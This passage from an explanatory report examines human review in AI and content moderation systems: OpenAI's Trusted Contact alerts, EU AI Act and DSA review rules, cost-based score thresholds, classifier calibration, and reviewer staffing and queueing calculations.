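But a dangerous case has to get through every step to reach the police. Suppose the software flags 80% of dangerous users, the first reviewers forward 80% of those, and investigators refer 80% of the cases they receive. Only about 51% of dangerous users would be referred to the police, although each step looks fairly reliable by itself. OpenAI's statement doesn't include these rates, so outsiders can't tell which step misses the most cases. It also sets no target time for any step except the ban, which is immediate. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI banned the user but didn't refer the case to the police.

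OpenAI is also vague about appeals. It says that it reviews them "to confirm the outcome", but not whether a new person does the review or whether the reviewer sees any new evidence. An appeal is more likely to find a mistake if the second reviewer forms a view before reading the first reviewer's conclusion.

### Trusted Contact: approving an alert

In May 2026, OpenAI began offering adults a feature in which a person reviews the case before the company alerts someone the user has chosen. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that a user can nominate one adult, such as a friend or relative, whom the company may alert if the user seems to be at serious risk of self-harm. The contact has to accept the invitation within a week.

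If software detects a possible serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact, encourages the user to reach out to the contact themselves, and suggests ways to begin. A small team of specially trained people then reviews the situation. If they agree that the concern may be serious, the contact receives a short message by email, text or in-app notification, saying that self-harm came up in a potentially concerning way. The message contains no chat details or transcript. OpenAI says that every notification gets this human review before it goes out and that it tries to complete the review in under one hour.

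Only the alert waits for review, so the chat can continue throughout. There is a good reason to have a person approve the alert, since a mistaken one is hard to undo. The friend can't forget being told that someone may be suicidal, and the user may never confide in ChatGPT or the friend again. But the delay falls on the users the alert is meant to protect. Even an hour, which is quick for a review team, may be far too long for someone who has already taken an overdose. OpenAI reduces the harm from this delay by not making everything wait for the reviewer. ChatGPT can direct the user to a crisis line immediately, and the early notice may prompt the user to call the contact first.

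The early notice also lets users know when someone may read a very private conversation. According to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, if a user doesn't receive the notice, OpenAI will not send the conversation for human review under this feature or alert the contact. The drawback is that a user who doesn't want help can stop typing or move to another service before the reviewer has decided.

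The feature's coverage is narrow. It is optional and unavailable in shared workspaces such as business and school accounts. The current help page describes the trigger as talk of suicide, while the May announcement referred more broadly to self-harm. If reviewers apply the new wording literally, someone who describes cutting themselves without mentioning suicide might not qualify. OpenAI also warns that the feature is not an emergency service and that a contact may not always be reachable.

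OpenAI has published a target but no results, so nobody outside the company knows how often reviewers meet the one-hour limit or how many alerts prove justified. A similar feature for teenagers, which notifies parents after software and human reviewers detect possible acute distress, has already drawn criticism. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report that found this failure. Parents can't tell whether the software missed the chat, a reviewer dismissed it or the message went astray, because in each case they hear nothing.

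### Label or review: Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act

European law makes human review an alternative to labelling for some published text. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) of the AI Act has required organisations to disclose when they use AI to generate or manipulate text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. The consolidated text of July 2026, reproduced in Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, lifts this duty if the published text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

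The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) define human review as a deliberate examination of the substance, including at least a check of the facts, by someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement. A spelling check, an automated review or a cursory approval does not qualify, and neither does an editorial policy that nobody applies to the text. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but national regulators will probably start from them.

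The Commission's examples and definitions lead to these results:

| What the organisation does | Must it disclose the use of AI? |
| --- | --- |
| A newspaper publishes an AI summary of an article after an editor has checked its substance | No, if someone holds editorial responsibility |
| A website has a second AI system edit an article, and a person checks only the grammar | Yes |
| A weather service posts an AI-written storm warning without review | Yes |
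| A public official approves an AI-written safety warning on behalf of the responsible agency | No |
| A company publishes AI-written sustainability reports after its compliance staff have reviewed them | No, if someone holds editorial responsibility |
| A clinic sends an AI-drafted reply to one patient | Not under this rule, because private correspondence is not published |
| A broadcaster shows a deepfake that an editor has checked | Yes, because the review exemption covers only text |

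A label can help when a hold would take too long, as with the storm warning. The weather service can publish at once, disclose the use of AI and have a forecaster check the text afterwards. But a label doesn't correct a wrong evacuation route, so a service that can spare five minutes should still have someone read the warning first.

The exemption also affects where the reviewer sits, because it no longer applies if an AI system substantially changes a text after an editor has signed it off. A tool that automatically shortens approved articles for a phone app could easily make such a change. A publisher can avoid the problem by locking the text on approval and sending any later AI rewrite back to the editor. The European Commission also says that publishers should make public, somewhere easy to find, who holds editorial responsibility and how to contact them.

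### Complaints to platforms: Article 20(6) of the Digital Services Act

Online platforms have a different duty, which begins only when someone complains. Article 20 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires them to let users challenge moderation decisions, including decisions to leave reported content up. Paragraph 6, as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, requires platforms to decide these complaints under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff, and not "solely on the basis of ...". A platform can therefore remove a post automatically, but must involve a person if the user contests the removal.

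How much human involvement the law requires is disputed. Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman argue in *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA's Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) that the law does not require a person to examine every complaint. They note that the relevant article of the law refers to supervision. Recital 58, part of the law's explanatory preamble, states that complaint-handling systems should be "subject to human review where automated means are used", and they read this as a duty to oversee the system as a whole.

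Griffin and Stallman's practical argument is that reviewers would have too many complaints to handle well. YouTube removed 9 million videos and 1.16 billion comments in three months. If users contested 1% of those removals and each complaint took one minute to review, reviewers would need about 2,100 hours a day. Griffin and Stallman expect overworked reviewers to mostly confirm the software's decisions. They would rather have a smaller, better-paid team study representative samples of decisions and use the mistakes to improve the software. These reviewers would also need to know what triggered each flag to correct the cause.

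There is a strong case for using sampling to improve software, but it does little for a user whose complaint is not in the sample. The legal argument for sampling is weaker than the practical one. Paragraph 6 of Article 20 applies to "decisions", and a recital can help to interpret an article but can't override it. A platform that lets software reject a complaint with no human involvement would take a considerable legal risk. Closing an appeal unread because time has run out, as Meta's system did in the 2024 Oversight Board case, would be hard to defend even on the looser reading, because Article 20 also requires platforms to handle complaints diligently.

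The European Commission has started to examine how platforms handle appeals. In its preliminary findings, it treats effective appeals as a core obligation, and platforms could be fined up to 6% of global revenue, according to RPC's *Commission presses platforms on appeals notice and action and transparency under DSA* (2026).

Platforms can limit the risk and the workload by matching the review to what the user stands to lose. For hidden comments, software can group near-identical complaints so that a qualified person decides each group and checks a sample from it. Losing an account is far more serious, and Griffin and Stallman themselves say that a user facing complete removal from a platform should generally be able to appeal to a human representative and discuss the case, with narrow exceptions such as spam and duplicate accounts.

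## Setting the score thresholds

An organisation that uses classifier scores to choose which items people review usually needs two thresholds. Software releases items that score below the lower threshold, blocks those that score above the upper one, and sends the rest to reviewers. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) describes two such fixed thresholds as the existing practice on platforms. Where to set each threshold depends on the consequences of releasing, blocking or reviewing an item.

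### Deriving the thresholds from costs

Let *p* be the probability that an item breaks the rule, *M* the cost of missing a violation and *r* the cost of one review. *W* is here the cost of wrongly blocking an acceptable item, rather than of making it wait. If reviewers are always right, the average costs are:

| Decision | Average cost |
| --- | --- |
| Release | *p* × *M* |
| Block | (1 − *p*) × *W* |
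| Review | *r* |

Review is cheaper than release when *p* is above *r*/*M*, and cheaper than blocking when *p* is below 1 − *r*/*W*. People should therefore review items for which

*r*/*M* < *p* < 1 − *r*/*W*

If *M* = 100, *W* = 20 and *r* = 1, the lower threshold is 1/100, or 0.01, and the upper one is 1 − 1/20, or 0.95. Only the ratios between these values matter, so they can be in any common unit. An item with an even chance of breaking the rule has an expected loss of 50 if released and 10 if blocked, so a review, with a loss of 1, is much better than either. At *p* = 0.98, blocking has an expected loss of only 0.4, so a review isn't worthwhile.

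A long queue raises the cost of each review, *r*, because each new case delays the ones behind it. If *r* rises to 4, the band shrinks to between 0.04 and 0.80. Software then releases items scoring between 0.01 and 0.04 unread and blocks those between 0.80 and 0.95, although the content has not changed. If *r* passes about 16.7, the band disappears, and the lowest-cost policy is a single threshold at *W*/(*M* + *W*), or 0.167, with no reviewers.

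Fixed thresholds don't adjust to these changes. Lykouris and Weng point out that such thresholds send reviewers too many borderline posts in busy periods and leave software to make mistakes in quiet periods that idle reviewers could have prevented. One remedy is an admission rule that depends on the length of the queue.

Average harm can also be a poor guide to what needs review. If every post in a group is mildly annoying, a reviewer learns little by opening them one at a time. But if a group has the same average because most of its posts are harmless and a few are dangerous, a reviewer can pick out the dangerous ones. Lykouris and Weng therefore argue for sending reviewers posts from groups in which harm varies widely, even if the group's average is not borderline.

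### Putting numbers on the costs

The cost of a review is the easiest to estimate. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) multiplied reviewers' time by their hourly pay. It estimated the cost of a mistake from the customers a business would lose, and concluded that a review cost about 0.64 times as much as a mistake. If *M* and *W* are both 1 and *r* is 0.64, the band is empty and software should decide everything. The paper's results still favour review for most of the models it tested, but its formula counts the benefit of catching an error twice, because it charges for each missed error and also gives a credit for each caught one.

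Lost customers are also a narrow measure of harm. A woman in a sexualised AI picture may never have used the service that made it, so her distress would not appear in its revenue. Including such distress could make *M* many times larger. Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, calls the right threshold "a contested value judgment, not an engineering constant". This seems correct, because we can't use accounting to determine how many blocked jokes are as bad as one missed threat.

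It can help to work out how serious an error the current thresholds imply. If a service releases everything below 0.2, it is treating a missed violation as no worse than the cost of five reviews. If it blocks everything above 0.8, it is treating a wrongful block as no worse than that same cost. Managers who find either valuation absurd should move the corresponding threshold.

### When reviewers make mistakes

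The derivation assumed that reviewers are always right, and Lykouris and Weng make a similar assumption. Suppose instead that reviewers recognise a share *s* of violations and wrongly block a share *f* of acceptable items. The average cost of a review becomes

*r* + *p* × (1 − *s*) × *M* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *W*

With *s* = 0.8, *f* = 0.05 and the original costs, the band runs from about 0.025 to 0.46, instead of 0.01 to 0.95. The upper threshold falls so far because a reviewer who misses one violation in five will release a lot of harmful content when most items are harmful. At *p* = 0.9, the average cost is about 19 for a review and 2 for a block.

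This probably exaggerates the effect, because many items that score 0.9 are blatant violations, which reviewers are likely to miss less often than subtle ones. But an organisation that sends high-scoring items to reviewers "to be safe" should check how many they let through.

### What a low base rate does to the queue

Suppose a service produces 10 million outputs a day and 0.1% of them, or 10,000, break a rule. Its operator can choose between two settings for the threshold at which software flags an item:

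| | Looser setting | Stricter setting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recall | 90% | 75% |
| False positive rate | 1% | 0.2% |
| Violations flagged | 9,000 | 7,500 |
| Acceptable items flagged | 99,900 | 19,980 |
| Total flags | 108,900 | 27,480 |
| Precision | 8.3% | 27% |
| Violations missed | 1,000 | 2,500 |

Most flags fall on acceptable items, as with the 1,000 images earlier. At the looser setting, more than nine in ten do. The stricter setting cuts the reviewers' workload by three-quarters but misses 1,500 more violations a day.

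The looser setting finds 1,500 more violations than the stricter one but adds 81,420 flags, or about 54 reviews for each extra violation. If a review costs 1 and a missed violation costs 100, the looser setting is better. If congestion raises the cost of a review to 4, each extra violation costs about 217 to find, and the stricter setting is better. The two-threshold rule gives the same answer. About 1.8% of the extra items are violations, which is above the lower threshold of 0.01 when a review costs 1 but below the lower threshold of 0.04 when it costs 4. The number of staff needed for either setting also depends on how long each review takes.

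A base rate of 0.1% is realistic for a large platform. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimated that bullying and harassment made up 0.07% to 0.08% of views (not posts) on Facebook, and violent and graphic content about 0.09%. Test sets usually contain a far higher share of violations, and in Yadav's main set it was 37% of comments. At a base rate of just 10%, the looser setting would have a precision of about 91%, so an operator should expect much lower precision in use than in a vendor's test.

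### Meta's move to higher thresholds

Meta's content moderation is a large real example of the trade-off. In December 2024 Meta was removing millions of items a day, and it estimated that one or two in every ten removals may have been mistakes. In January 2025 it announced changes to reduce these mistakes. It raised the thresholds of its automated systems, sometimes required several layers of review before a removal, and switched off systems that its audits found were making too many mistakes. Meta says that mistakes in the United States fell by half between the last quarter of 2024 and the end of the first quarter of 2025.

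Over the same period, bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, and violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. Meta attributed the first rise to a spike in March and the second partly to its efforts to reduce mistakes. One would expect higher thresholds to cause a rise, but Meta changed too many things at once for anyone to isolate their effect.

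The digital-rights group SMEX objects that Meta now measures violating content under the looser rules it adopted in January 2025. Allowing a post that no longer counts as a violation can't raise the total. This is a serious objection to treating the figures as evidence that users saw little more harm. It applies less to the fall in mistakes under Meta's own rules, but looser rules also change which removals count as mistakes.

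Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of the content produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. This more flattering figure is a share of all items produced, whereas the earlier one was a share of items removed. Meta counts hundreds of billions of items produced, and 0.1% of 200 billion would be 200 million wrongful removals. The new figure therefore doesn't show how likely it is that a removed post was taken down by mistake.

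### Checking that a score is a probability

The two-threshold rule requires a probability, but many classifier scores are not reliable probabilities. A classifier is well calibrated if about 70% of the items it scores 0.7 violate the content policy, and similarly for other scores. A poorly calibrated classifier may still rank items sensibly, but an operator who sets a threshold of 0.95 can't assume that items with that score have a 95% chance of violating the policy.

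Yadav tested a cheap commercial model, which the paper leaves anonymous, on 142,658 comments from news sites. Several people had rated each comment. Where the model gave a probability of 0.97 that a comment was toxic, only 49% of raters on average agreed. If 0.49 is the true probability of a violation, blocking such comments automatically would cost about 10 each under the costs above, against 1 for a review. (A split among raters isn't quite the same thing as a 49% chance of a violation, as Yadav acknowledges.)

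Expected calibration error is a common summary measure. To calculate it, a tester groups items by score, finds the gap between each group's average score and its actual share of violations, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. For Yadav's model, the error was 0.33 on a random sample of comments. Converting the scores with a curve fitted to human ratings reduced it to 0.13.

Scores can be well calibrated on average but far off near a threshold. Suppose 9,900 of 10,000 items score about 0.01 and 1% of them break the rule, so their scores match the actual rate. The other 100 score about 0.95, but only 55 of them break the rule. The expected calibration error is only 0.004, yet if those 100 items were blocked automatically, 45 of the blocks would be wrong. Operators should therefore check calibration around each threshold separately.

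Models built for this work often have the same problem. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine guard models, which are language models trained to judge whether a prompt or a reply is safe. Across 12 benchmarks, the lowest average calibration error was 14.4% for prompts and 11.4% for replies. Several models gave most of their answers with more than 90% confidence. These are older models, but Yadav found errors of 12% to 43% in five guard models used to judge news comments.

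The usual fix is to have people label a random sample and adjust the scores to match. Liu and colleagues tried temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw outputs by a single number to make its probabilities less extreme. It reduced the average error on replies for eight of the nine models, by at most 3.4 percentage points, and made the best-calibrated model worse. They tuned it on one small dataset, so a service with labels from its own traffic could probably do better.

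Getting enough labels is hardest at the lower threshold. Among 1,000 items with a true violation rate of 1%, a reviewer would find about 10 violations, but the count could easily be 5 or 15 by chance. An operator would need several thousand labels near that threshold to place it with much precision.

### Asking a language model how sure it is

An operator that uses a general language model as its classifier can ask the model for a probability along with the verdict. Research from 2026 suggests that this works well for some models and very badly for others.

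ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 leading models 200 multiple-choice questions and asked how confident they were in each answer. They used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and a model that guessed every time and honestly reported 25% confidence would get 0.1875. The two best models scored 0.103, but five of the 15 did worse than the honest guesser. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last at 0.367, behind older Google models. It nearly always stated a confidence near 25% or above 80%.

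Those questions covered arithmetic, spatial puzzles and facts unavailable to any model, so the scores don't apply directly to moderation. But Flash-Lite is a small, cheap model of the sort an operator might choose for millions of checks a day, and its result shows that a newer model isn't necessarily better calibrated.

Smaller models can be even more overconfident. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), the main models' stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy on a difficult test. The probabilities the models assigned to the words of their answers were also too high, but by much less.

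Adjusting the scores afterwards can't fully solve this. If a model's score is 99% for almost everything, an operator can learn that 99% means 60%, but still can't separate the items that need review from the rest. The missing information may exist inside the model. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a well-calibrated signal of accuracy in models' internal activity, almost unrelated to their stated confidence. Only an operator with access to the model's internals could use that signal.

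The direct evidence on moderation is more encouraging but limited. Yadav asked 14 leading models for the probability that a comment was toxic and found calibration errors between 0.05 and 0.19. The test used only 56 comments, too few to rank the models or set a threshold near 0.01.

Bachar and colleagues had more success treating stated confidence as one signal among several. They combined it with the probabilities of the answer words and let the model reply that the evidence or the policy was inconclusive. A small statistical model then estimated whether the verdict was right. They measured these estimates with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct verdict gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. For GPT-4o mini on a text test, AUROC rose from 0.84 with the best single signal to 0.93 with the combined signals. On short videos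 the gains were smaller, and some models got worse. Stated confidence still helped, since removing it raised costs by roughly 5% to 15%. Asking the models to reason before answering made them more confident and harmed their calibration.

### Different thresholds for categories and languages

A single pair of thresholds for all content would be right only if every category had the same costs and the same calibration. The costs below are invented, but they show how far apart sensible thresholds can be:

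| Content | *M* | *W* | *r* | Release below | Block above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crude insult | 5 | 20 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| Threat against a named person | 500 | 20 | 1 | 0.002 | 0.95 |
| The same threat, in a language with few reviewers | 500 | 20 | 4 | 0.008 | 0.80 |
| Nude image of a real person | 1,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.50 |

In the third row, reviewers who read the language are scarce, so the formula's thresholds block more of its speakers' acceptable posts and release more threats unread. The shortage is fixed in the formula, but an organisation can hire more reviewers, and should consider doing so before accepting worse treatment for some of its users.

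Calibration can differ by language too. If 70% of English items with a score of 0.7 break the rule but only 40% of Swahili ones do, a shared threshold will block far more acceptable content in Swahili. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* says that the new model was more accurate than its predecessor, especially in languages other than English, and that its scores reflect how likely an item is to break OpenAI's policy. Customers still need to check the scores on their own content, because their own rule on violence, for example, may be stricter or looser than OpenAI's. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide suggests using category scores to fill human-review queues, but warns that a model's refusal of a harmful request can also trigger a flag.

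Thresholds also interact when one policy uses several scores. Suppose software removes a post if any of nine classifiers flags it, and each classifier has a false positive rate of 1%. If their errors are independent, the software will remove about 8.6% of acceptable posts, even though each classifier looks accurate by itself.

Son and colleagues addressed this in 2022 by choosing all the thresholds together. A platform first writes its policy as a logical rule, such as "a child is present, and there is a weapon or violence". Their method then searches for the thresholds that give the highest recall while keeping precision above a target. They suggest setting that target no lower than the precision of human reviewers, so that the platform doesn't have to put a number on how bad mistakes are. If the policy changes, the platform can rewrite the rule and repeat the search in seconds without retraining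 any model.

In a test on a Korean hate-speech dataset with nine categories, the method could automatically remove 85% of harmful posts at a target precision of 95%. Choosing each threshold separately removed 49%, and using 0.5 for every category failed to reach the target precision. A model trained specifically for the policy removed 87%. At the same precision, the method could release only 17% of harmless posts without review.

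Son and colleagues also used 23,596 items from Azar, a live video chat app, where experts had set ten thresholds by hand. At a precision of 98.5%, the joint method found 6.5% more of the harmful content than the experts' thresholds did. This modest gain required no new model. A platform that copies the method should test the result on new items, because thresholds tuned to one sample can perform worse on others.

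### Choosing what to review when capacity is fixed

In practice an organisation often knows how many items its reviewers can handle and has to choose thresholds that fill their time. Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, proposed a way to measure how well the model and the reviewers then perform together:

Combined accuracy = model's accuracy + share of items reviewed × review efficiency

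Review efficiency is the share of reviewed items that the model would have got wrong. Suppose a model is 92% accurate and people review 5% of its items. If the model would have been wrong on 40% of those, the combined accuracy is 94%. If it would have been wrong on 10%, the same amount of review raises accuracy to just 92.5%.

Kivlichan and colleagues trained several classifiers on comments from Wikipedia discussion pages and simulated a reviewer who was never wrong and could check between 0.1% and 20% of comments. They compared sending the reviewer the comments with the highest toxicity scores with sending those whose scores were closest to 0.5. Sending the comments closest to 0.5 raised review efficiency by more than 30 percentage points, and on Wikipedia comments it improved the combined system more than any change of model did. This is probably because the model was already right about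 most of the highest-scoring comments, so reviewers only confirmed its classifications. When reviewers could check a larger share of comments, sending the highest-scoring ones became as efficient, and sometimes more efficient.

The result depends on treating both kinds of mistake as equally bad. If a missed violation is five times as bad as a wrongful block, the items with the highest expected loss when left to software are those with a probability near 0.167, not 0.5. Yadav tested this five-to-one ratio and measured the average loss, where lower is better. Sending reviewers random comments gave 0.546, while sending those with adjusted probabilities nearest 0.5 was slightly worse, at 0.554. Ranking comments by the expected loss from the automatic decision, which is the smaller of *p* × *M* and (1 − *p*) × *W*, gave 0.505. Perfect knowledge would have given 0.417, so this ranking achieved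 about a third of the possible improvement over random selection.

An organisation may also want people to judge content that is open to dispute, such as satire or coded insults, but score thresholds are a poor way to find it. In Yadav's main test, the model was often confident about comments that divided the human raters, and its uncertainty was slightly worse than chance at identifying the most disputed ones (AUROC 0.46). Asking the model six narrower questions, such as whether a comment was obscene or threatening, and measuring how undecided its answers were raised this to 0.75. But the improvement did not carry over to hate speech from another platform, where the figure was 0.52. Until there is a more dependable signal, it is safer to name the disputed types of content in the rules and send a share of that content to people regardless of its score.

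### Why good thresholds go out of date

Kivlichan and colleagues also tested their classifiers, which they had trained on Wikipedia pages, on a million comments from news sites. For the basic classifier, the chance of scoring a toxic comment above an acceptable one fell from 97% to 78%. An operator who tracked only accuracy would have thought the classifier had improved, because its accuracy rose from 92% to 96%. Accuracy rose because toxic comments were rarer on the news sites, and when they are rare a model can be accurate by passing nearly everything.

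A change in what users make can also leave a threshold wrong, even if every item still scores the same. Suppose half of the images that score 0.5 break the rule, and then a craze for undressing people in photographs triples the ratio of violations to acceptable images. If each kind of image still gets the same scores as before, 75% of those at 0.5 now break the rule. With the same lower threshold, the operator will release three times as many violations for each acceptable image as before.

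Replacing the model that generates the content can have a similar effect. Liu and colleagues used one guard model, Llama Guard, to check ten language models' replies to prompts written to defeat their safeguards. Its calibration error was 10.5% on replies from Llama 2 and 49.4% on replies from Solar. A company that upgrades its chatbot therefore needs to recheck its thresholds even if the filter stays the same. The filter may also change, and OpenAI tells customers that they may need to recalibrate policies based on its moderation scores as it upgrades the model behind them.

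Even the standard for a violation can change. Meta reported that adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025 because it had improved reviewers' training and changed how they labelled samples. A classifier calibrated to the old labels would have seemed to get worse when the labelling changed.

An operator can detect these changes with two sets of labelled items. Running a fixed set through the classifier after every update shows whether the scores have changed. A new random sample every week or month shows whether the generator or its users have started to produce different content. Reviewers should also relabel part of the fixed set from time to time, because otherwise a change in their own standards would look like a change in the content.

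## Calculating staff and waiting time

Thresholds also determine how many reviewers an organisation has to employ. At the looser of the two settings above, a service with 10 million outputs a day produces 108,900 flags. If each review takes 60 seconds, reviewing them all takes 1,815 hours a day. A reviewer on an eight-hour shift might have six productive hours after breaks, meetings and training, so the service needs 303 reviewers on shift each day. Because flags arrive every day but reviewers work five days a week, the service needs about 424 reviewers in total.

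The stricter setting, with 27,480 flags, would need about 107 staff. The extra 317 people at the looser setting would find 1,500 more violations a day, or fewer than five each. That may be worth paying for if the violations are death threats, but probably not if they are crude insults.

There can be more reviews than flags. Makhijani and colleagues explain that at Facebook, two users who report the same post create two jobs, and a report about a whole page may be split into separate jobs for its posts. Some videos return to the queue for another review later. Productive time is also hard to measure. Facebook estimates inactivity from signs such as an idle mouse and keyboard, but a reviewer watching a ten-minute video may touch neither. If reviewers actually have five productive hours rather than six, the service needs about 85 more staff.

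### Corrections to the basic figure

The 424 staff could handle the flags only if every case were simple, nobody took a holiday and cases arrived exactly when someone was free. The table corrects for this with invented but plausible assumptions:

| Step | Assumption | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic workload | 108,900 flags at one minute each | 1,815 hours a day |
| Specialist cases | 2% of flags take 15 minutes instead of one | 2,323 hours |
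| Second opinions | These add 10% to the work | 2,556 hours |
| Spare time | Reviewers spend 90% of their available time on cases | 2,839 hours |
| Reviewers on shift | Six available hours each | 473 people |
| Seven-day cover | A five-day working week | 663 people |
| Leave, illness and long courses | Each person is away for eight weeks a year | 783 people |

The specialist cases are only 2% of the flags but add 28% to the work. An operator should therefore plan with the average review time, not the median, which would still be one minute here. Specialists are also hard to replace at short notice. TSPA notes that platforms often give high-risk investigations to their own employees, who handle tens or hundreds of cases while general review teams handle thousands.

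Limits on exposure to disturbing material may require training more people rather than hiring more. Suppose 10% of the flags are graphic and take about 182 hours a day to review. If each person may spend at most three hours of a six-hour reviewing day on them, the service needs 61 people a day for this work instead of 31. If those people spend their other three hours on milder cases, the total number of staff needn't rise, but about twice as many people need preparation and support. If they can do no other work, the service needs 30 more people on duty each day.

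Small teams struggle to staff nights. A week has 168 hours, and a reviewer who works on cases for six hours a day, five days a week, covers 30 of them. Keeping one person working on cases at all times therefore takes 5.6 staff, before allowing for leave. A large team can spread its shifts, but a team for one language often can't. In the first half of 2024, TikTok had six moderators for Estonian and eight for Croatian, who also covered Serbian, according to Euronews (2024). It had none dedicated to Maltese or Irish. The six Estonian moderators would be barely enough to keep one person working at all times, and only if none of them took leave.

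### Why reviewers need spare time

A review team needs some idle time, even if paying for it seems wasteful, because a team that is always busy can't catch up after a burst of arrivals. Suppose ten reviewers take a minute per case and ten extra cases arrive at once. At 80% utilisation the team has spare capacity for two cases a minute, so it clears the extra ones in about five minutes. At 95% this takes 20 minutes, and at 99% it takes 100, by which time another burst will probably have arrived. Quiet periods don't make up for this, because reviewers can't work on cases that haven't arrived.

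The standard formula for a queue that several people share is Erlang C, named after a Danish engineer who studied telephone exchanges. Let *n* be the number of reviewers and *h* the average time per case. The workload, *a*, is the number of cases arriving per minute multiplied by *h* in minutes, and the utilisation, *u*, is *a*/*n*. The chance that a new case has to wait is

*C* = *T* / (*S* + *T*)

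where

*T* = (*a*ⁿ / *n*!) / (1 − *u*)

*S* = 1 + *a* + *a*²/2! + … + *a*ⁿ⁻¹/(*n* − 1)!

The average wait, including the cases that don't wait at all, is then

*C* × *h* / (*n* × (1 − *u*))

With ten reviewers, one-minute cases and eight arrivals a minute, *u* is 0.8 and *C* is about 0.41. The average wait is 0.41/(10 × 0.2), or about 0.2 minutes. The wait rises steeply because it is divided by 1 − *u*, the share of reviewers' time that is spare, so halving that share at least doubles the wait.

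| Utilisation | One reviewer | Ten sharing a queue | 100 sharing a queue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 4 minutes | 0.2 minutes | under 0.01 minutes |
| 90% | 9 | 0.7 | 0.02 |
| 95% | 19 | 1.7 | 0.1 |
| 99% | 99 | 9.6 | 0.9 |

A large team can be busier than a small one without making cases wait longer. Ten reviewers who are busy 95% of the time keep the wait to 1.7 minutes, but a lone reviewer could match that only by being busy no more than about 62% of the time. This is another reason small languages cost more per case. If a manager gives the smaller Estonian team the same utilisation target as the English team, Estonian cases will wait longer even though both teams appear equally well staffed.

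Waits also grow in proportion to the time each case takes. If the ten reviewers are specialists who need half an hour per case, the average wait is about six minutes at 80% utilisation and 50 minutes at 95%. At 95% utilisation, they would usually miss a one-hour target such as Trusted Contact's, because the review takes another 30 minutes.

Some cases wait much longer than the average. With ten reviewers, one-minute cases and 99% utilisation, the average wait is 9.6 minutes, but about one case in 20 waits more than half an hour.

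Erlang C assumes that cases arrive at random but at a steady average rate, that reviewers take them in order, and that review times follow a particular spread, with many short cases and a few long ones. In real queues, the average rate rises during busy hours. Suppose the ten reviewers are 95% busy on average, but arrivals run 20% above the average for three hours every evening. By the end of those hours, 252 cases are waiting, and a new one will wait about 25 minutes instead of 1.7. An operator should therefore do the calculation for the busiest part of the day and treat the result as a rough guide.

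### Facebook's simulation of a busier team

Makhijani and colleagues model Facebook's review system with a simulator, QUEST, which replays past cases against reviewers' actual schedules and skills. They reject closed-form formulas for this system because arrival rates change, there aren't always enough reviewers for the work, and cases move between queues when, for example, no available reviewer reads the language.

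In one example, reviewers in Texas handle queue A, while those in India and the Philippines handle queues B and C. Managers are considering moving queue B to Texas. Texas has 1,660 reviewer hours available either way, and the move would raise its workload by 3%, from 1,601 hours to 1,653. Utilisation would rise from 96.4% to 99.6%, and average turnaround time would rise from 189 seconds to 1,343 seconds (about 22 minutes).

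This is close to what the simple formula predicts. Spare time falls by a factor of about eight, from 59 hours to 7, and turnaround time rises by a factor of about seven. The exact numbers are less reliable than the pattern, since the turnaround times are simulated and Facebook disguised some of the paper's other figures. About 54 more reviewer hours, or nine six-hour shifts, would bring utilisation back to 96.4%.

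A simulation can test such a move without affecting real cases. A live trial would also be hard to interpret, because reviewers who work on several queues spread the effects of a change from one queue to another. Managers can also add invented cases, such as 200 hours of extra work, to see how a surge would affect a queue. Much smaller organisations could do the same, since Facebook built QUEST on SimPy, a Python library, and the main inputs are records of when cases arrived, how long each took and when reviewers were logged in.

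### When arrivals exceed capacity

When utilisation is above 100%, the queue keeps growing, so the average wait never stabilises. If 110,000 cases arrive each day and the team can review 100,000, the backlog grows by 10,000 a day. After 30 days it contains 300,000 cases, and a new case will wait three days if reviewers work in order of arrival.

The team may not look as if it is failing, because its daily output is steady, its reviewers are fully occupied, and the wait on the second day is still only a few hours. The number of decisions per day will not show the problem, so it is better to track the age of the oldest open case.

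The backlog also remains after the surge ends. If arrivals fall back to 100,000 a day, the team can keep up, but every new case still waits three days. Raising capacity to 110,000 a day would clear the backlog in another 30 days.

### Deadlines in the United States and India

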